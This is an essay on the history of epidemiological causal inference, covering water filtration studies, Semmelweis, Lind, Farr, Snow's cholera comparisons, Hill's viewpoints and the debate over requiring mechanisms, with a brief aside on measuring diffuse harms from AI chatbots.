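Pettenkofer's sewers and spring water still helped Munich, because they kept excrement away from people's mouths. But his mistake mattered when a city had to choose between measures, since someone who believed him would spend money on drains and see little reason to hurry to build water filters. Hamburg had had sewers for fifty years when the epidemic came, but its filters, which opened in 1893, were still under construction.

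### How many deaths did clean water prevent?

Economists have argued for twenty years about how much clean water contributed to the long decline in deaths from all causes. A cholera epidemic does not answer that question, because it shows only what bad water can do in a few weeks.

In 2005 David Cutler and Grant Miller published an influential study of 13 large American cities between 1900 and 1936. These cities began to filter and chlorinate their water at different times, so the two economists could see whether deaths fell in a city after its own start date by more than they were falling elsewhere. In simplified form, studies of this kind fit an equation such as:

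log(death rate) = β × filter + city effect + year effect + other factors

The "filter" term is 0 before a city filters its water and 1 afterwards. The city effect removes permanent differences between cities, and the year effect removes whatever happened everywhere at once, such as the influenza of 1918. β is the remaining change associated with the filter.

Cutler and Miller attributed 43% of the fall in total mortality and 74% of the fall in infant mortality to clean water. *Erratum* later corrected an arithmetical slip in these figures. Their combined estimate for filtration and chlorination was −0.13 on the logarithmic scale, which means a 12% fall in the death rate. Total mortality fell by 30% over the period, so clean water explained about 41% of the fall; they had got 43% by dividing 13 by 30. The slip mattered more for infants, where the corrected share was 59%.

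Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019) made much larger corrections in *Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, which returned to the original records and extended the study to 25 cities and to 1940. They found that filtration sharply reduced typhoid and that infant mortality fell by 11 to 12% when a city began filtering its water. Total mortality fell by only 1 to 2%, too little to distinguish from no effect. Chlorination, sewage treatment and bacterial standards for milk had no visible effect on the overall decline in mortality.

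*Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2019), a reply to criticism, traces the gap between the two studies to problems in Cutler and Miller's data. Cutler and Miller had miscopied 79 of their 410 counts of infant deaths. They had also used one method to estimate city populations up to 1917 and another afterwards. The table shows how the estimated effect of filtration alone changed.

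| Estimate | Fall in total mortality | Fall in infant mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, 13 cities | 15% | 35% |
| Same cities, copying errors corrected | 12% | 12% |
| Same cities, one method for population | 8% | 12% |
| 25 cities, 1900–1940 | 1–2% | 11–12% |

The dispute over population concerns the denominator of the death rate. Before the 1920 census, officials estimated each city's population by assuming that it was still growing as it had between 1900 and 1910. Detroit was growing far faster than that, so they estimated its 1917 population at just over 600,000, whereas a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives more than 800,000. Detroit's death rate that year was 1,894 per 100,000 people using the smaller figure and 1,405 using the larger one. A city's death rate could therefore appear to drop merely because the method changed.

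Cutler and Miller (2020), in *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"*, accepted the copying errors but defended their population figures. They still attributed 38% of the fall in total mortality to filtration. The two teams had also picked different years for the change in Philadelphia, which opened its filters one after another between 1902 and 1909. To test how much the dates mattered, Cutler and Miller tried all 8,192 combinations of the two teams' dates, and every result stayed within the margin of error of their original estimate. That margin is wide because the data cover only 13 cities, so the test offers limited reassurance.

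Anderson and colleagues have the stronger case on population, since the 1920 census showed that some of the earlier figures were badly wrong. They also point out that a later paper co-written by Cutler used the same 13 cities and found that filtration lowered total mortality by only about 4%. By their own preferred methods, filtration explains 8 to 14% of the decline. The two sides now nearly agree on the size of the effect for infants, though not on whether it is surprising. Cutler and Miller suggested that breastfeeding had protected many babies from bad water. Anderson and colleagues replied that most mothers in Chicago did not rely on breast milk alone, and that babies commonly got a gruel made with water and cow's milk.

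### Europe, and why the estimates differ

German cities built waterworks and sewers in the decades when their death rates almost halved. *Sanitary infrastructures and the decline of mortality in Germany, 1877-1913* (Gallardo Albarrán, 2020) finds that the two together explain at least a fifth of the fall in overall death rates and a quarter of the fall among infants. Deaths began to drop only after the works opened. Deaths from murder, suicide and accidents showed no such link, as one would expect if the works were responsible rather than some general improvement in city life.

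The German study also found that piped water achieved little where there were no sewers. A house with a tap produces far more dirty water than a house with a bucket, and without a drain that water collects in the yard or the cesspit. Sewers also help explain the small American effects. Every major American city already had them by the early twentieth century, so Anderson and colleagues could measure only what filtering the water added. They cite research on Massachusetts between 1880 and 1920, when towns were still building sewers, which attributes about a third of the fall in child mortality to the combination of clean water and sewers.

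The starting date also matters because a measure introduced late has fewer deaths left to prevent. NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* acknowledges that deaths were already falling quickly when its data begin.

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Gallardo-Albarrán reviews many such studies and concludes that infant mortality fell by roughly 10 to 30% after cities provided clean water and sewers, but this range is the size of the drop, not its share of the whole decline. In Cutler and Miller's 13 cities, infant mortality fell by 62% overall, so the corrected 12% drop from filtration accounts for about a fifth of the decline, which is not far from the German result.

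The method has its own weakness, which the same review points out. When cities act at different times, the early ones become part of the comparison for the late ones. If a filter saves more lives each year as it comes to serve more homes, deaths in the early cities keep falling, and a late city's filter can look as though it did nothing. In theory, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. None of the reviewed studies had dealt with this problem.

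Clean water and sewers together probably prevented a substantial minority of deaths, especially among infants. Filtering the water probably helped less in cities with good drains. Researchers still don't agree on what caused most of the decline in American mortality.

### When a measure works under a wrong theory

The histories of quarantine and sanitation suggest four conditions for acting well on a mistaken theory. A measure must cut the real route of transmission, people must comply with it, someone must compare its results with what happened elsewhere, and it must be reversible. The first two determine whether the measure works. Exeter was lucky to escape the worst of the 1849 cholera without any formal comparison. When a measure fails, a city needs comparison to find out and reversibility to recover. These conditions come from a few famous episodes, so they can serve as a checklist but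 may not hold in every case.

A measure adopted for reasons unrelated to disease can still block the route by which a disease spreads. Engineers first developed water filters to remove colour and cloudiness, as Anderson and colleagues note, but Altona's sand beds also stopped most of the cholera bacteria. The cordons of 1831 failed because they stopped travellers but not the river water that carried cholera. Other measures block only some of the routes. American filtration plants cut deaths from diarrhoea among children under two by 15% in the cooler months but had little visible effect between June and September, according to NBER, probably because food or other people were spreading the summer infections.

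In 1894 Paris required landlords to connect their buildings to the sewers. *Sewers’ diffusion and the decline of mortality* (Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal, 2016) finds that nearly all new buildings complied, since builders could put in the pipes from the start. Owners of older buildings had to pay for the conversion and an annual fee, and in poor districts they could not expect to recover the money in rent. They fought the law in court, and the city enforced it selectively. Ten years later only half of all buildings in Paris were connected, although most of the sewers had been in place since the 1880s. The delay probably caused deaths. The study also finds that a rise of 28 percentage points in a neighbourhood's connections was associated with about one more year of life expectancy, but this association loses statistical significance when the calculation allows for a separate trend in each neighbourhood.

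A filter at a waterworks treats the whole supply, so only the company has to comply and nobody has to persuade thousands of landlords. But a single lapse there can expose everyone the waterworks supplies, as it did in East London.

The boundary street in Hamburg is the best example of a useful comparison, because the people on either side lived in much the same conditions but drank different water. The result therefore counted against Pettenkofer's theory as well as in favour of filters. In the 1840s, London's sewer commissioners measured their flushing by the cubic yards of filth removed, and by that measure it was a success. To discover the damage, they would have had to compare deaths among people who drank from different sources, as the physician John Snow did a few years later.

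Reversing a measure can be quick if the old arrangement is still in place. In 1848 a company began supplying Newcastle and Gateshead with water from Whittle Dean, a stream ten miles away, and in the cholera of 1849 one of the towns had 41 deaths per 10,000 people. By 1853 the stream could not meet demand, so the company started pumping from the Tyne again as well. Cholera returned, and the rate in that town reached 178. *Fermenting Alvine Excretions as a Source of Disease* reports that a public outcry forced the company to stop using the river on 15 September. The Tyne water had left the pipes by about the 17th, and deaths declined from then on. The timing alone proves little, because epidemics also subside by themselves, but people in the same area who drank from pumps had suffered only diarrhoea.

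London, by contrast, could not return to removing waste with carts and shovels once householders had given up their cesspools and connected their toilets to the drains. The only remedy was to build more sewers, which took until the 1870s. Prussia was more careful. Its government was unsure what sewers would do to the rivers, so it prohibited cities from pouring untreated sewage into them.

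## How causes were found by comparison before germ theory

Comparing results can show whether a measure works and help find the cause of a disease. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, James Lind, Ignaz Semmelweis and John Snow used comparisons to narrow down the cause of a disease, although none could identify the vitamin or bacterium involved. William Farr had more data on cholera than Snow and a formula that fitted it closely, yet for years he blamed the wrong cause.

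### Twelve sailors with scurvy

Scurvy rots the gums, weakens the legs and eventually kills. It comes from a lack of vitamin C, which chemists did not isolate until around 1930. According to the James Lind Library, 80 of the 350 sailors on the British warship *Salisbury* fell ill with it during ten weeks at sea.

On 20 May 1747 Lind, the ship's surgeon, chose twelve scurvy patients whose cases were "as similar as I could have them". They lay in the same part of the ship and ate the same gruel, broth and puddings. He then gave each pair a different treatment. *A Treatise on Scurvy*, which Lind published in 1753, lists the treatments as a quart of cider a day, elixir of vitriol (dilute sulphuric acid), vinegar, sea water, a medicinal paste, and two oranges and a lemon.

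The two men who ate the fruit made astonishing recoveries, according to the Claude Moore Health Sciences Library. The cider drinkers improved slightly, and the other eight men did not improve. Although there were only twelve men, luck is not a good explanation. If two of them were going to recover whatever they took, and Lind had assigned the treatments at random, there was a 1 in 66 chance that both would get the fruit. But he did not say how he assigned the treatments, so he may have given the fruit to men who were already likely to recover.

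Lind himself did not treat the trial as conclusive. *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)*, a 2002 article, points out that he thought scurvy came from faulty digestion, and that the trial looks much less decisive in the context of his whole book. The Royal Navy did not issue citrus juice to its sailors until more than forty years after he published the book.

The navy then weakened the cure without realising it. In the 1860s it replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Many people believed the acid in the fruit prevented scurvy, and limes are just as sour as lemons. But lime juice has only about a quarter as much vitamin C, and processing and storage destroyed much of that. Few sailors fell ill at first, since steamships had shortened most voyages and crews ate fresh food more often. A naval expedition to the Arctic in 1875 and 1876 suffered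 badly from scurvy even though its ships carried lime juice. Some doctors later lost faith in citrus fruit altogether and blamed tainted meat.

Lind's trial had given some evidence against the acid theory, because the four men who took sulphuric acid or vinegar did not get better. But it could not show which ingredient of the oranges and lemons cured scurvy. To switch safely from lemons to limes, the navy needed either to know that ingredient or to compare the two fruits directly. Researchers in London finally made that comparison in 1918, using laboratory animals.

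### Two maternity clinics in Vienna

In the 1840s, childbed fever, an infection that women catch during or soon after giving birth, was killing patients at the General Hospital in Vienna. The hospital had two free maternity clinics. In *Die Aetiologie, der Begriff und die Prophylaxis des Kindbettfiebers* (1861), Semmelweis explains that from October 1840 all the male students, who were learning to be doctors, trained in the first clinic, and all the female students, who were learning to be midwives, trained in the second. The clinics took turns admitting patients on a fixed timetable, so a woman's clinic usually depended on when she arrived.

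According to an English translation of the same book, *Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1983), the death rate in the first clinic averaged three times that in the second over six years. Semmelweis also wrote that it was five times as high in 1846, but his figures for that year, about 11.4% and 2.8%, make it about four times as high.

Semmelweis worked as first assistant in the first clinic, and he used the difference between the clinics to test other explanations. Many doctors blamed some influence in the atmosphere, but both clinics were in the same hospital and shared the same air. Others blamed overcrowding, but when he sorted the first clinic's months by how many women it had admitted, the less crowded months were no safer. Women in the first clinic gave birth on their backs, while those in the second lay on their sides. He had women in the first clinic lie on their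 sides too, but deaths there stayed high.

*A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* (Stang, Standl and Poole, 2022) describes further clues. Women whose cervix opened slowly nearly always fell ill in the first clinic, but slow opening was harmless in the second. Semmelweis estimated that a woman in the first clinic whose cervix took three days to open had at least thirty internal examinations. Deaths in the first clinic were also about twice as common in December as at their summer low. In winter the students practised surgery on corpses before the four o'clock ward round, but in summer they did so afterwards because of the heat.

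In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, a professor at the hospital, died after a student cut him with a scalpel during an autopsy. His body showed much the same damage as the bodies of women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying "cadaverous particles" from the autopsy room to the maternity ward. The midwives did not attend autopsies. Hands washed with soap still smelled of corpses, so in mid-May he told everyone in the first clinic to wash theirs in a chlorine solution.

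Stang and colleagues recalculated the first clinic's death rates from the monthly records.

| Period | What was happening in the first clinic | Women | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 – October 1846 | Doctors and students did autopsies | 18,793 | 2,117 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 – March 1847 | Another assistant and his students rarely did autopsies | 1,523 | 75 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | Semmelweis was back as assistant | 312 | 57 | 18.3% |
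| May 1847 | Chlorine washing began mid-month | 294 | 36 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 – February 1849 | Chlorine washing continued | 6,189 | 122 | 2.0% |

The fall in deaths in November 1846 came six months before anyone used chlorine, but Semmelweis realised that it fitted the theory. He often dissected women who had died, and he had probably infected many patients himself, since deaths had fallen when he left the post and risen when he came back.

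In 1848, the only full calendar year of chlorine washing, both clinics had a death rate of 1.3%. Sinclair's *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (1909) reports that no patient in the first clinic died in March or August that year.

The death rate rose above 4% for a time in the autumn of 1847. Semmelweis blamed careless washing in September, then a patient with a discharging cancer of the womb in October and another with a diseased knee in November. He therefore widened his theory from corpses to any decaying animal matter. This brought it closer to the truth, since the bacteria that cause childbed fever can come from living patients too. But he found these explanations only after the deaths, and someone with a wrong theory could have done so just as easily.

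### How sound was the Vienna evidence?

The timetable made the comparison between the clinics largely fair, but the first clinic had such a bad name that women tried to arrive on the other clinic's days. Stang and colleagues think that healthier women probably managed this more often, which would have left the first clinic with weaker patients. Semmelweis did not record the women's health on arrival, so nobody can now correct for any difference.

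Another fault made the first clinic look safer than it was. When too many women were ill, the staff moved them to other wards, and their deaths were left out of the clinic's figures. Semmelweis reported that the transfers stopped once chlorine washing began. Stang and colleagues checked whether uncounted deaths could still explain the improvement. The clinic recorded 45 deaths in 1848, and another 360 women would have had to die elsewhere in the hospital for the true rate to have stayed at its 1846 level, which they consider unrealistic.

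They also think Semmelweis was wrong about overcrowding. In periods when the clinics were not moving large numbers of sick women away, crowded months had higher death rates. Overcrowding still does not explain the gap between the clinics, but it may have added to the danger.

Some of Semmelweis's opponents, including the Würzburg obstetrician Friedrich Scanzoni, kept blaming overcrowding, while others blamed foul air, the weather or the season. Semmelweis asked them to give up these older theories, but he could not show what the particles were or how they caused fever. He had given some rabbits a similar disease by injecting them, but he could not explain why other injected rabbits stayed well. He also hurt his case by waiting until 1861 to publish a full account, writing at great length and insulting his critics in open letters.

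A sceptical doctor could have tried washing hands with chlorine without accepting the theory. It took little effort, the doctor could stop at any time, and the first clinic's records suggested that it could save about nine women in every hundred.

### Farr's law of elevation

William Farr ran the statistical department of the General Register Office in London, which recorded every death in England and Wales. After the cholera epidemic of 1848 to 1849 he compared the deaths in London's 38 registration districts with their wealth, crowding, water supply and height above the Thames. Height gave the most regular pattern. Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, sets out the formula that Farr published in 1852:

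C = C′ × (e′ + a) / (e + a)

C and C′ are the cholera deaths per 10,000 people in two places, e and e′ are their heights in feet above the river's high-water mark, and a is a constant, 12.8. Farr added about 13 feet to each height because Londoners lived in houses, on average about that far above the ground. If a district 70 feet up had 27 deaths per 10,000, the formula gives 27 × 82.8 ÷ 362.8, or about 6, at 350 feet. The actual figure was 7.

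| Height in feet | Deaths per 10,000, from the formula | Deaths per 10,000, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 177 |
| 10 | 99 | 102 |
| 30 | 53 | 65 |
| 50 | 34 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 350 | 6 | 7 |

Few social statistics fit a curve this well. The law also suited the miasma theory, since Farr believed that rotting matter on low ground gave off a poison that thinned out as it rose. He obtained an estimate that about four million gallons of water evaporated from the Thames in London each day in summer. Liverpool's medical officer then grouped his city's districts by height and found that they followed the same law.

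Farr's report also contained the evidence for a better explanation, the water supply. Extracts in the General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation* list cholera deaths by water source. Districts that drew from the Thames upstream, at Kew and Hammersmith, had 15 deaths per 10,000 people. Districts supplied by smaller rivers had 48, and those supplied by the Thames between Battersea and Waterloo Bridge had 123. The last group included the low-lying districts south of the river, so people on the lowest ground were also drinking some of the dirtiest water.

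This is confounding. If water gets dirtier as the ground gets lower, a formula based on height will predict deaths well even if height has no effect. The close fit showed that deaths followed a regular pattern across London, but not which of the factors that changed with height was responsible. The results from Liverpool could not settle this either, because low-lying areas have many disadvantages in any city.

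The exceptions to Farr's formula, which related cholera deaths to elevation, were more informative than its overall fit. Westminster had the lowest death rate of the nine lowest-lying districts, and it was the only one supplied by the Chelsea company, which filtered its water carefully. Snow, in *On the mode of communication of cholera* (1855), pointed out that Brixton, 56 feet above the river, had 55 deaths per 10,000. Farr's formula gives about 32 for that height. Snow also noted that a hospital and two prisons on very low ground had largely escaped cholera, and that all three had their own deep wells.

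*John Snow, William Farr and the 1849 outbreak of cholera* (Bingham, Verlander and Cheal, 2004) reanalyses Farr's data on 38 districts with a method that weighs several possible explanations at once, and finds that the water supply was important. Farr did not have that method, but he could have compared districts at the same height with different water supplies.

### Two water companies in the same streets

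Snow, a London doctor who specialised in anaesthetics, had argued since 1849 that people catch cholera by swallowing something from the bowels of earlier patients. The illness starts in the gut, usually without fever, so he reasoned that the poison must enter through the mouth. Sewage in drinking water could then spread the disease across a whole city.

He could test this in South London, where two water companies, the Lambeth and the Southwark and Vauxhall, had once competed for customers, and their pipes ran side by side in many streets. During the 1849 epidemic, both took dirty water from the Thames in central London. In 1852 the Lambeth moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, out of reach of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall kept its intake at Battersea.

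When cholera returned in July 1854, Snow got the addresses of the dead from the General Register Office and went to the houses to ask which company supplied their water. Many tenants did not know because the landlord paid the bill, so he took a small bottle of their water home and added silver nitrate, which reacts with salt. The Southwark and Vauxhall company's water, drawn at Battersea, contained about forty times as much salt as the Lambeth company's, drawn at Thames Ditton, so he could tell them apart by sight. Of the first 44 deaths he investigated, 38 were in houses that Southwark and Vauxhall supplied and four were in houses that Lambeth supplied.

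The table shows the first seven weeks of the epidemic, with rates recalculated from Snow's counts. He gave 59 as the rate for the rest of London, but this seems to be a slip.

| Water supply | Houses | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315.4 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37.5 |
| Rest of London | 256,423 | 1,422 | 55.5 |

The relative risk between the two companies is 315.4 divided by 37.5, or about 8.4. It had been about 14 in the first four weeks and fell to about five in the seven weeks after the period in the table. (Snow printed 537 deaths per 10,000 houses for Southwark and Vauxhall in those seven weeks, but his counts give 588.) Snow expected the gap to narrow because more of the Lambeth company's customers would catch cholera from other people as the epidemic grew.

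The mixture of customers made most other explanations unlikely. Neighbours on different supplies lived at the same elevation and breathed the same air, and each company served rich and poor, in large houses and small ones. Few residents had chosen their supplier with cholera in mind, since an owner or earlier occupier had usually made the choice years before. The result was a natural experiment in which about 300,000 people were, as Snow wrote, divided into two groups "without their choice, and, in most cases, without their knowledge".

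### Problems with Snow's figures

Snow's argument requires a comparison within the mixed streets. As Eyler explains, however, Snow did not know how many houses each company supplied there, so his table divides the deaths by all the houses each company supplied anywhere. Edmund Parkes, a doctor who reviewed the book in 1855, noticed this. Many of the Southwark and Vauxhall company's customers lived in low, poor districts that the Lambeth pipes did not reach. In Snow's detailed tables, 738 of the 1,263 deaths in Southwark and Vauxhall houses come from such places.

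The same tables allow a rough correction. In the sixteen areas that both companies served, there were 525 deaths in Southwark and Vauxhall houses and 94 in Lambeth houses. About 301,000 people lived in these areas, and the Registrar-General estimated that the Lambeth company supplied about 174,000 people. If all of Lambeth's customers lived in these areas and everyone else there drank Southwark and Vauxhall water, the death rates were about 41 per 10,000 for Southwark and Vauxhall and 5.4 for Lambeth, a relative risk of between seven and eight. Some Lambeth customers lived elsewhere, and allowing for them lowers the relative risk to about six. The mixing was also less complete in some of these areas than in others, but Snow's mistake over the denominator did not create the difference.

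The salt test also had a flaw. Snow discovered afterwards that seawater reached Battersea in dry weather, so the saltiness of the water there varied about twentyfold. In January 1851, chemists had found only about twice as much salt in the Battersea water as he later found in the Lambeth water. The test probably worked during the dry summer of 1854, but it could have misled him in a wetter year.

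Snow also compared deaths in 1849, when both companies supplied dirty water, with deaths in 1854, which required neither the test nor a count of houses. In the twelve areas supplied only by the Southwark and Vauxhall company, deaths rose from 2,261 to 2,458 (9%). In the sixteen areas supplied by both companies, they fell from 3,905 to 2,547 (35%). The fall was greatest where the Lambeth company had the most customers. One of those places was full of yards for treating animal skins, which people had often blamed for encouraging cholera.

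Snow's critics accepted much of this evidence but not his explanation. Parkes recalled that people had swallowed cholera evacuations without harm, and that the women who washed patients' clothes had not been especially likely to fall ill. The official committee on the 1854 epidemic agreed that dirty water had contributed, but believed that the poison could develop in either air or water. It complained of a "rivalry of foulness between the two", the source of the title of *A Rivalry of Foulness* (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, 1998). The committee's argument was reasonable for London as a whole, where dirty air and dirty water usually went together, but much weaker for two houses in the same street.

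### The Broad Street pump

Snow already suspected that water spread cholera when he went to Broad Street. *Map-making and myth-making in Broad Street*, by Brody, Rip and colleagues, explains that he interrupted his work in south London to investigate the outbreak there, and that he looked at the water straight away because of this hypothesis. In a popular version of the story, he plotted the deaths on a map, saw that they surrounded a pump, and ended the epidemic by having its handle removed.

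The cholera outbreak in Soho, London, began on the night of 31 August 1854. John Snow persuaded the parish authorities to take the handle off the Broad Street water pump, which they did on 8 September.

| Date in 1854 | New attacks that proved fatal |
|---|---|
| 31 August | 56 |
| 1 September | 143 |
| 2 September | 116 |
| 4 September | 46 |
| 6 September | 20 |
| 8 September, handle removed | 12 |
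| 10 September | 5 |

Fatal attacks had peaked a week before the pump handle came off on 8 September. Of the 571 that Snow could date, 516 happened before that day. More than three-quarters of the people in the worst streets had fled within six days, leaving far fewer to infect. Snow himself wrote that it was impossible to decide whether the well was still dangerous when the handle came off. Removing it was still sensible, because nobody could know that the danger had passed.

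His evidence against the pump came from asking what people drank. Of the 83 early deaths he investigated, 73 were in the area the pump served. Of those 73, 61 had drunk its water, six had not as far as anyone knew, and he could learn nothing about the other six. The people who had escaped were just as useful as evidence. Only five of the 535 inmates died at a nearby workhouse, which had its own well. At the death rate of the surrounding streets, more than a hundred would have died. None of the seventy or so men at the Broad Street brewery died either. They drank beer, and the brewery had its own well.

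The most persuasive case was that of a widow miles away in Hampstead, who liked the taste of the Broad Street water and had a bottle brought to her by cart. She drank some on 31 August and died of cholera two days later. A niece who shared the water and then went home to Islington also died. Neither place had any other cholera at the time.

One reviewer objected that London had so many wells that any outbreak would have one near its centre. This is a good reason not to rely on a map alone, but it doesn't explain why the brewery and workhouse near the Broad Street pump had so few deaths, or why the widow who lived far away died after drinking its water.

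### What changed Farr's mind

Farr's opinion changed gradually between 1853 and 1866. In 1852 he called Snow's theory the most important yet proposed, but he was not convinced. When cholera returned in 1853, he asked every water company where it got its water and learned that the Lambeth company had moved its intake. He began to publish cholera deaths by water supply, and Snow probably learned of the opportunity in south London from a table published that November. In December, Farr reported that large differences in mortality remained after he corrected for elevation.

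The 1854 results persuaded him that dirty water was a major cause of cholera deaths, but he still thought the poison mostly entered through the lungs. Water in a cistern or drain could give off vapour in every room of a house, so a difference in deaths between the companies' customers did not prove that people had to drink the water to catch cholera.

The East London outbreak of 1866 finally convinced Farr that water spread almost all of the cholera in London. He showed that the death rate was especially high among people whose water came from one of the local company's reservoirs. He estimated that personal contact, air and sewer vapour together caused no more than five deaths per 10,000 people. Snow had died eight years earlier. Eyler points out that doctors had also become readier to believe in living agents of disease by 1866, so the new figures reached a more receptive audience. Farr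 never gave up his law of elevation, and he published a modified version of it in his report on the 1866 epidemic.

### Why Snow's comparison was better

Eyler considers Snow more dogmatic than Farr and less open to new evidence, but Snow had a better comparison. Farr's districts differed in height, water, wealth and crowding all at once, so his figures could support several explanations. In the mixed streets, Snow could compare next-door neighbours supplied by different water companies. Their death rates should have differed if water was the cause, and been the same if the cause was height and bad air. This comparison could therefore prove Snow wrong, whereas finding more districts that fitted Farr's curve would not have shown which theory was right.

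Snow was lucky to have those streets, but he also needed a theory to see why they mattered. He then had to go door to door, because the official records listed where people had died but not whose water they drank. Anyone looking for a diffuse harm from AI has a similar choice of whom to compare. A country where people use chatbots heavily differs from other countries in many ways, as a low district of London differed from a high one. Similar users of the same service who happen to get different versions of a model are more like the neighbours Snow compared.

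## Whether causation can be shown without a mechanism

Many doctors rejected Semmelweis's evidence because he could not explain how particles on a student's hands caused fever. Philosophers, epidemiologists and courts still disagree about whether it is reasonable to require such an explanation before accepting a causal claim.

### Hill's nine viewpoints

In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped link smoking to lung cancer, proposed nine viewpoints from which to judge an association. For him, the decisive question was whether the harm would become more or less common if the suspected cause changed. Working out how the change produced its effect might take years, and he did not think action always had to wait for that.

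| Viewpoint | Question to ask | Example from Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the harm among the exposed? | Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers |
| Consistency | Have different researchers found it in different ways? | 36 inquiries linked smoking to lung cancer |
| Specificity | Is the harm limited to certain people and diseases? | Nickel refiners had extra cancers only of the lung and nose |
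| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | A diet may cause a disease, or early disease may change the diet |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Lung cancer deaths rose with the number of cigarettes smoked |
| Plausibility | Does it make biological sense? | In the eighteenth century, nothing in biology explained why chimney sweeps got cancer |
| Coherence | Does it fit what is known about the disease? | Lung cancer became more common as smoking did |
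| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the harm? | A factory reduces the dust in a workshop |
| Analogy | Has something similar done similar harm? | After thalidomide caused birth defects, doctors could accept slighter evidence against another drug |

People often use Hill's nine viewpoints as a checklist, but Hill said that none of them could prove a cause and none was essential. He meant them to help people decide whether any other explanation was as likely as causation.

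Hill put strength first because confounding rarely produces a very large difference. The American statistician Jerome Cornfield had shown in 1959 that a hidden trait could produce a ninefold difference by itself only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Hill thought researchers would easily find a trait so closely tied to smoking. Deaths from coronary thrombosis, a blocked artery in the heart, were at most twice as common among smokers, and he accepted that diet or lack of exercise might explain much of that difference. Diffuse harms often involve even smaller differences. In the worked example of 20,000 teenagers, the relative risk of depression associated with chatbots was 1.2, and a modest difference in how well the two groups slept could produce a risk of that size.

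Hill did not require a plausible mechanism, because what seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist whose example of an absurd inference was a ship's passenger blaming his typhus on vermin from the bodies of the sick, although body lice do in fact spread typhus.

His best case for acting without a mechanism came from a nickel refinery in South Wales. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners, sixteen died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, compared with one expected from national death rates. Eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when even one death would have been surprising. All the extra deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. The refinery had made changes in 1923, before anyone suspected a hazard, and no man who started work after that year developed nasal cancer, although nobody had identified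 the substance responsible.

Hill ended by arguing that different actions need different amounts of evidence. He thought relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because restricting it wrongly would do no great harm. Fair evidence would justify replacing a suspect oil in a factory. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or a fuel they liked to burn at home.

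### The Russo–Williamson thesis

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a stricter standard than Hill's. They argued that to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally need to show both that the cause changes how often the effect occurs and that some mechanism explains the change. The word "normally" allows for unusual cases in which one of the two seems to be missing.

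*A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis* (Wilde, 2024) sets out two main arguments for the thesis. One is that chance, bias or confounding can produce a correlation, and evidence of a mechanism helps rule these out. The other is that doctors use causal claims to explain illnesses as well as to prevent them, and on Russo and Williamson's account an explanation has to point to a real mechanism.

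Critics reply with cases in which people knew the cause before the mechanism. Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded in 1962 that smoking causes lung cancer, and suggested public education and limits on smoking in public places. The philosopher Donald Gillies argues that the mechanism was still only plausible in 1976. Doctors also accepted that soot caused cancer in chimney sweeps, and that electrical stimulation of the brain helped people with Parkinson's disease, before they knew how either worked.

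Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, thinks that researchers should look for mechanisms but shouldn't require one before accepting a causal claim. Semmelweis was wrong about how childbed fever developed, yet his evidence that disinfecting hands prevented it is still good. Under such a requirement, if nobody had ever discovered germs, doctors could go on dismissing that evidence however many hospitals confirmed it. Broadbent also points out that every mechanism is made of smaller causal steps, each of which would need its own mechanism, and so on without end.

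Buis and van Roosmalen (2021) give an example of this regress in *Turtles all the way down*. Lower blood pressure may prevent strokes because blood vessels tear less often. Someone could then ask how that works in the cells, and then in the molecules, but a doctor does not need those answers to treat the patient.

Defenders of the thesis have two main replies. The first is that a statistical study can itself provide evidence that some mechanism exists, even if it gives no details. *Mechanistic evidence* (Illari 2011) distinguishes the method used to collect evidence from what the evidence is about, and concludes that only weaker versions of the thesis are worth supporting. Gillies gives the second reply, which requires only that a mechanism be plausible. Wilde objects that this second reply weakens the thesis in a way that abandons the argument about explanation.

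Much of the dispute depends on whether researchers must know how a mechanism works or only that one exists. If they only need to know that one exists, and a good trial can show this, the thesis rules out very little. Requiring them to know the steps would have delayed action on smoking by years. Gillies's compromise, which asks for a plausible mechanism, is more reasonable, but the essayist who wrongly laughed at the idea of catching typhus from vermin was also asking for one.

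### The black-box debate

In 1994 two epidemiologists argued about the same problem. Petr Skrabanek, in *The Emptiness of the Black Box* (1994), attacked "black box" epidemiology, which links exposures to diseases without asking what happens in between. He complained that thirty years of research on coffee and heart disease had variously found that coffee raised the risk, lowered it or had no effect. A review of 35 studies, published over two decades, had found no clinically important link between coffee and bladder cancer. He also thought it biologically implausible that power lines caused cancer, because walking through the Earth's magnetic field produces stronger electric fields in the body than overhead lines do.

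His analogy to suicide prevention was weaker. He argued that removing one means of suicide need not reduce suicides overall, so researchers had to understand the psychology first. But when Britain replaced poisonous household gas with natural gas in the 1960s and 1970s, total suicides in England and Wales fell by about a third. The gas industry removed this means for everyone without knowing why any individual was suicidal.

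David Savitz's *In Defense of Black Box Epidemiology* (1994) presents a thought experiment in which a careful study finds more disease among people with more exposure. Laboratory research might support the result, might not exist, or might have repeatedly failed to find a mechanism. Savitz asks whether the study itself should be interpreted differently in each case.

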